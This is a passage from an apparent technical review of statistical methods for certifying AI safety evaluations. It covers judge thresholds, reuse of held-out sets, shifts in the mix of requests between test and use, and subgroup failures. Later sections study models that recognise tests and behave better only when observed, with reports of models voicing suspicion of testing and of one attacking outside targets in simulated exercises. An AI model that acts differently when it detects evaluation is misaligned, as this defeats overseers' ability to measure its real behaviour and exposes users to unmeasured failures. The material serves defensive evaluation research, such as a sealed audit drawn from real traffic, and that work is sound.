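The simulated judges gave informative scores, the correlation within tasks ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and the tolerance was 10%. For each setting, the researchers ran 300 trials and measured the true error of every certified threshold on 150,000 new attempts. TASKBOOT's certificates were wrong in at most 1% of trials in every setting. The ordinary certificate did just as well. Its rate of wrong certificates rounded to zero in all 12 main settings and was at most 0.3% in three more that the researchers designed to make it fail.

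These results are compatible because the two checks measure different things. The threshold could earn its certificate on the web tasks only if its observed error was at most about 14.5%. The resampling audit treats the 32 observed tasks as the whole population, so the population's error is within that limit and the certificate is correct in the audit's simulation. The 17.5% is the chance that another batch of 32 such tasks would show an error above 20%, not the chance that the certificate is wrong. A rough calculation gives a similar number. The correlation reduces the 512 attempts to the equivalent of about 39 independent ones, so a batch's error has a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points and exceeds 20% about 16% of the time.

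Gan and colleagues similarly describe the audit as a measure of how much the error varies between collections like the observed one. That variation matters to a team that will use the judge on small batches. The audit also shows that the certificate overstated the precision for these data, since treating the attempts as independent gives a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But the audit cannot independently support TASKBOOT, which already requires the error to stay within the tolerance in 99.875% of task resamples. Auditing TASKBOOT in the same way on the same data would repeat the calculation that produced its certificate.

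The simulations measure the rate of wrong certificates only in the worlds they cover. The ordinary certificate did well in them partly because of the correction for 40 thresholds. At a tolerance of 10%, even a threshold with no observed errors must reject at least 64 attempts to be certified, compared with 29 at the full 5% level without the correction. Gan and colleagues report that they could not construct a world in which TASKBOOT failed, but both certificates fail in a simple one. Suppose there are 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, all attempts at a task have the same outcome, slightly more than 20% of tasks succeed, and the judge's scores are random. The true error is then above 20% at every threshold, so any certificate at a 20% tolerance is wrong.

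The ordinary certificate is issued whenever four or fewer of the 32 tasks succeed, which happens about 20% of the time. TASKBOOT seldom makes that mistake, but it has a different weakness at its strictest threshold, which rejects only about ten attempts. In more than 10% of datasets, none of these attempts was successful, so every resample has an error of zero and TASKBOOT, as its algorithm is written, certifies the threshold. Any bootstrap of a run with no observed errors has the same problem.

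The real data probably contain an example of the second weakness. In a collection of 21 attempts at seven coding tasks, TASKBOOT certified a threshold that rejected 13 attempts, at a tolerance of 10%. Most likely none of the 13 was a success, in which case the exact 95% upper bound on the error is 20.6%, about twice the tolerance. Gan and colleagues set this certificate aside because they had not validated the method for fewer than 20 tasks, but the weakness does not disappear at 20. Requiring a minimum number of rejected tasks would be a better safeguard.

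They also tested TASKBOOT on fresh tasks, by choosing thresholds on one set of tasks and measuring the error once on another. At a tolerance of 10%, the error was between 0.8% and 3.7% in all 12 audits. At a tolerance of 20%, the highest error was 11.6%. This is good evidence that these thresholds were safe for tasks of the same kind, but weak evidence about how often TASKBOOT issues wrong certificates, because the 12 audits came from only four collections, with three judges tested on each. Even if all 12 successes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong certificates would be 22%, and with only four independent successes it would be 53%.

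A certificate with a mathematical guarantee would avoid much of this uncertainty, but the ones that Gan and colleagues tried, including one that applied the exact bound to a single attempt per task, certified nothing on any of their seven collections. The correction for 40 thresholds is again part of the reason. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order at the full 5% level would cut the number of clean tasks required from 64 to 29, which their collections of 68 and 84 tasks might contain.

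### When the data are the whole population

Resampling is a sound way to measure an error rate if the claim is only about the data in hand. Haroon and Fleming make such a claim about their selections of recorded robot runs. Their pool of runs is finite and fully labelled, so when they redrew their calibration sample, the pool was the actual population and each draw repeated the real sampling process. The highest rate of false certificates they found, 7.8%, is therefore a direct measurement, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. They don't even need to resample, because a formula based on drawing without replacement gives the exact probability of a certificate.

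An AI developer could do the same with a log of real conversations. Suppose people grade 10,000 conversations and find 100 failures, exactly the 1% tolerance. A random sample of 350 from this log contains no failures 2.8% of the time, slightly less than the 3.0% for an infinitely large log with the same failure rate. The developer could run the full procedure, including an automated grader, on thousands of such samples and count the passes. This count would reflect failures the grader misses, which a formula based on independent trials leaves out.

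It would still apply only to that log. Haroon and Fleming found a gap of this kind between their data and the controllers trained on them. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the 25% tolerance, but the controller trained on those runs had an average safety cost of 58.9, against a limit of 20. In another comparison, controllers trained only on safe runs still exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks.

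### What repeated use does to a held-out set

A held-out set gives an unbiased result the first time because nobody has adapted the system to it. Suppose a model with a failure rate of p = 1% fails on four of 350 held-out prompts, and the developer trains it to handle those four correctly without changing anything else. The model is then certain to pass the second run. Its failure rate on new prompts is still close to 1%, so the false-pass rate of this two-step process is nearly 100%. Testing five unrelated versions on fresh prompts gave a false-pass rate of only 14.0%.

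The harm from reusing test data depends on how much the developer learns from each use. Suppose an outside tester keeps the prompts secret, reports only "pass" or "not passed", and stops at the first pass. The developer submits another version only after hearing "not passed", so the results cannot affect which version comes next. The Bonferroni correction therefore still works, and the tester can use the same 459 prompts for five versions while keeping the chance of any false pass within 5%. If the tester also reveals the number of failures or the failed prompts, the developer can adapt each version to the test, and this guarantee no longer holds.

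Even without any leak, a small held-out set is a poor guide for repeated choices. Gan and colleagues trained a judge in rounds on labels it had produced itself, and after each round they estimated the share of attempts it could safely reject. They had 175 attempts for making decisions and a separate test set for the final measurement:

| Judge | Estimate from the 175 attempts | Measured on the test set |
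|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| After one round | 38.9% | 58.5% |
| After two rounds | 48.6% | 46.5% |

The smaller set showed a large drop when the judge had slightly improved, and a recovery when it had become much worse. They concluded that 175 attempts could not support a rule for when to stop training, and recommended training for a fixed number of rounds instead.

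### Choosing what to collect next

The kind of fresh data an evaluator needs depends on what might be wrong:

| Doubt | Fresh data that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The model answered these prompts safely by chance and might not do so again | New responses to the same prompts |
| The prompts were unusually easy, or the team tuned the model to them | New prompts from the same source |
| Attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together | New tasks, with several attempts at each |
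| The grader misses failures | New human labels, including for responses that the grader marked as safe |
| The whole procedure passes unsafe systems too often | Complete test runs on new systems with known failure rates |

Data that are easier to collect often bear on a different question from the one in doubt. If a model always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others, a clean run on 350 prompts will stay clean however many times the evaluator repeats it. New prompts would reveal the problem, and 350 of them would give a second, independent verdict on that model. But that verdict is only one more of the 59 or more observations needed to check a procedure's claimed 5% error rate.

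## When the system or its inputs differ between test and use

Testing on fresh prompts from the same source can show whether a run with no failures was luck, but not whether that source resembles what users send. If users ask for different things after release, or if the system behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, a test with a claimed 5% error rate can be run correctly and still pass unacceptable systems most of the time. Kaur lists representative inputs as a requirement separate from sample size, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not meet it.

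### A different mix of requests

Suppose requests fall into several contexts, such as simple questions and long agent tasks, and the system fails at rate p_c in context c. Let t_c be the share of test prompts in that context and u_c the share of real requests. The failure rate in the test is Σ t_c·p_c, and the rate in use, p, is Σ u_c·p_c. deVadoss proves that

|Σ t_c·p_c − Σ u_c·p_c| ≤ D · (p_max − p_min), where D = ½ Σ |t_c − u_c|.

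Here p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest failure rates across contexts. D is the total variation distance, the share of prompts that would have to change context for the test's mix to match the real one.

To prove the bound, we subtract the same constant from every p_c. This leaves the difference between the two rates unchanged because the shares add up to one in both mixes. If the constant is midway between p_min and p_max, each p_c minus the constant is at most half the range in absolute value. Multiplying half the range by Σ |t_c − u_c|, which is 2D, gives the bound.

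Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of simple questions and 4.2% of agent tasks. The test contains 95% simple questions and 5% agent tasks, so the model's failure rate in the test is 0.4%. In use, agent tasks make up 25% of requests, and the failure rate is 1.2%. D is 0.2 and the range is 4 percentage points, so the two failure rates can differ by at most 0.8 points, which is how much they differ in this example. The model's failure rate in use exceeds the 1% tolerance, but it passes a 350-prompt test 24.6% of the time. If the test prompts had matched the mix in use, it would have passed 1.5% of the time. The worst case for these two mixes is a model that fails on 4% of agent tasks and never on simple questions. Its failure rate is 1% in use but 0.2% in the test, and it passes 49.6% of the time.

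An evaluator who can justify limits on D and on the range can subtract their product from the tolerance. In this example, that means testing at 0.2% instead of 1%, which takes 1,497 clean prompts instead of 299. The evaluator can't make this correction if the test leaves out a context, because the failure rate there could be as high as 100%. If 1% of real requests come from such a context, failures there could use up the whole tolerance. The bound also assumes that the failure rate within each context stays the same. A new tool or a model update can change that rate, so deVadoss ties every result to one frozen configuration.

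The developer may also have a reason to choose a mix of contexts that makes the system look safer. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight contexts with failure rates between 1% and 12%. The developer could shift the declared mix towards contexts with failure rates at or below the 5% tolerance. An auditor then drew 400 trials from the declared mix and applied the exact test at a 2.5% level. In the 421 deployments with a real failure rate above 5%, honest developers passed 0.2% of the time, while developers who chose the most profitable mix passed 45.7% of the time.

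deVadoss proposes a fine, charged after release, that is lowest on average for the true mix and rises with the squared distance from it. When the weight on the fine was ten times the value of passing, the pass rate fell back to 0.2%. The theorem behind the fine promises much less. With these settings, it allows the declared mix to hide up to 4.9 percentage points of extra failures, nearly the whole tolerance. The fine also requires someone other than the developer to see the real traffic.

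### An acceptable average with a failing group

Even with the right mix, a system can have an acceptable average failure rate and fail one group of users far more often. deVadoss calculated how often a system passes if it fails 15% of the time for one group and 2% of the time for everyone else, again with a tolerance of 5% and a level of 2.5%:

| Group's share of requests | Overall failure rate | Passes with 400 trials | Passes with 1,600 trials |
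|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 84.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.65% | 62.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33.0% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

The overall rate is below 5%, so a larger test makes a pass more likely. These passes are correct if the tolerance applies to the overall rate, but they are all false passes if it applies to each group separately.

An overall test rarely happens to include enough trials from one group to show whether that group meets the limit. A group that makes up 10% of requests contributes about 40 of 400 trials, but supporting a 5% limit at this level takes at least 72, even with no failures. To give a group with a 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing its own test, the evaluator needs 312 trials from it. If the group makes up 1% of requests and the evaluator samples at random, that means 31,200 trials in all. If the evaluator can identify the group's requests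 before grading, only the 312 need grading. If the system has to pass every group's test, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, for the same reason as with attack categories.

An average error rate can be low even when the rate for one type of error is high. OpenAI reported that in workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome 3.4% of the time overall, but the rate for unauthorised transactions was 6.8%. With the default instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 4.3%. OpenAI set no tolerance for these tasks, but if it had been 5%, the version with the higher rates would have passed on its average and failed on transactions.

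### When the system recognises the test

An AI system can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises each test item with probability d, and recognition lowers its failure rate on that item from p to p(1 − ε). Its failure rate in the test is then

d·p(1 − ε) + (1 − d)·p = p(1 − dε).

If the rule allows up to k\* failures in n trials, and outcomes are independent, an unacceptable system passes with probability

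P(Binomial(n, p(1 − dε)) ≤ k\*).

In the running example of 350 prompts, a model with p = 1% that fails 60% less often on items it recognises passes 3.0% of the time if it recognises none of them, 8.6% if it recognises half, and 24.6% if it recognises all. This changes the count in the same way as a grader who misses a share dε of the failures, but regrading can't recover these failures because they never happened in the test.

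deVadoss applied the formula to the 400-trial test, which passes a system with 11 failures or fewer. The tolerance is 5%, the level is 2.5%, and recognition again removes 60% of failures. The figures are calculations for invented systems, and deVadoss tested no real model. The top row below extends the same calculation to a system exactly at the tolerance:

| Failure rate in use | No items recognised | A quarter | Half | All |
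|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 8.0% | 25.6% | 89.0% |
| 6% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |

The second column also applies when an auditor secretly draws the items from real traffic, since the system then has nothing to recognise.

In the formula, recognition is a separate event for each item, but a system might recognize that the whole session is a test. If that happens half the time, a system with p = 6% passes about 37% of the time instead of 8.7%. This is the average of its chances of passing when it doesn't recognize the test (0.2%) and when it does (74.3%). Kaur makes a related point about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. All the results then depend on that one decision, which limits how much evidence further tests can add, however many are run.

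A model might also be most likely to recognise a test on the items that matter most. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests in use, all of them extreme scenarios that look contrived in a test, and it recognises those in the test and behaves well. With d = 1% and ε = 1, the formula predicts a pass rate of 3.1%, but the model actually passes every time.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises and often considered whether the exercise was simulated. The institute could not yet tell whether considering this affected the model's actions. If a system behaves worse in tests than in use, the false-pass rate falls, but so does the test's power.

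### How often models voice suspicion

Because nobody can observe d directly, laboratories count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using simulated tools, and found such remarks in 9.6% of runs. The rate was 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

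A monitor flagged 34 Astra runs for serious misbehaviour, and the model voiced suspicion in about 5,200. If suspicion arose at random, it would have hidden about four more flags, even if it prevented every failure in those runs. But if it arose mainly in runs that would otherwise have gone wrong, it could have hidden far more than 34. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonable evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it does not establish either model's failure rate in use, and the comparison could not exclude tasks in which a model was suspicious without saying so.

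Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found much higher rates in scenarios built to tempt Astra into deception or sabotage. The model voiced suspicion in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI holds that evaluators can treat tests in which a model reasons about its grading or monitoring much like tests it saw during training.

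In the running example, an evaluator could try to correct for a recognition rate of 50.6% by assuming that recognised items never fail and lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.494%. Passing would then require 605 clean prompts instead of 299. This correction is sound only if the model voices every suspicion and recognises hard and easy items equally often. The cards don't support either assumption.

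Counts of such remarks can also change for reasons unrelated to recognition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports about 30% more of them for Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary page called *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic attributes the rise mostly to more frequent refusals and to changes in how the model words them. OpenAI's later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects later models in the series to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. If so, d would be close to 1, and the false-pass rate would depend almost entirely on how much better the models behave when they know they are being tested.

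### Drawing the test from real use

deVadoss's sealed audit avoids the need to estimate d. It works as follows:

1. Before a period of use begins, an auditor picks n of the next N requests at random and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. The commitment hides the list but prevents the auditor from changing it later.
2. The system handles all N requests as usual.
3. Independent judges grade the outcomes of the chosen requests afterwards.
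4. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

The system's behavior can't depend on whether a request is on the list, so the system fails on listed requests as often as on others. The sample also follows the real mix of requests, so it gives fresh data on both doubts in this section. The exact test therefore keeps its nominal level for that period of use, provided the grading is correct.

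The same sample can also be used to check the evaluator who tested the system before release. If the evaluator predicted a failure rate, the prediction can be penalised by its squared error against the sealed outcomes. This penalty is lowest on average when the prediction equals the failure rate in use. If the prediction were scored against a test the system can recognise as a test, the average penalty would instead be lowest for a prediction of p(1 − dε).

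Judges must be able to tell afterwards whether each request ended in a failure, which is easier for a deleted file than for bad advice whose effects appear months later. They must also be independent of the developer, who could otherwise remove failures from the record. The system must not be able to observe the judging while it acts. If chosen requests ran more slowly or triggered extra logging, the system could recognise them, and the formula for recognised tests would apply again. deVadoss leaves open the case where the system's own behaviour changes what people ask of it, so that the mix of requests shifts after the audit. Repeated audits also have to share an error budget, like any other repeated certification.

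The greatest drawback of a sealed audit is that it needs real use, so an unacceptable system can do harm before the verdict. A developer can reduce the harm by starting with a small, closely supervised release. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra under restricted deployment inside the company before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, and a sealed audit could run during such a period. But employees send different requests from the public, and OpenAI warns that its results from internal traffic do not directly measure safety outside the company. To extend a sealed result from employees to the public, the developer would again need a limit on D and on how much failure rates vary between contexts.
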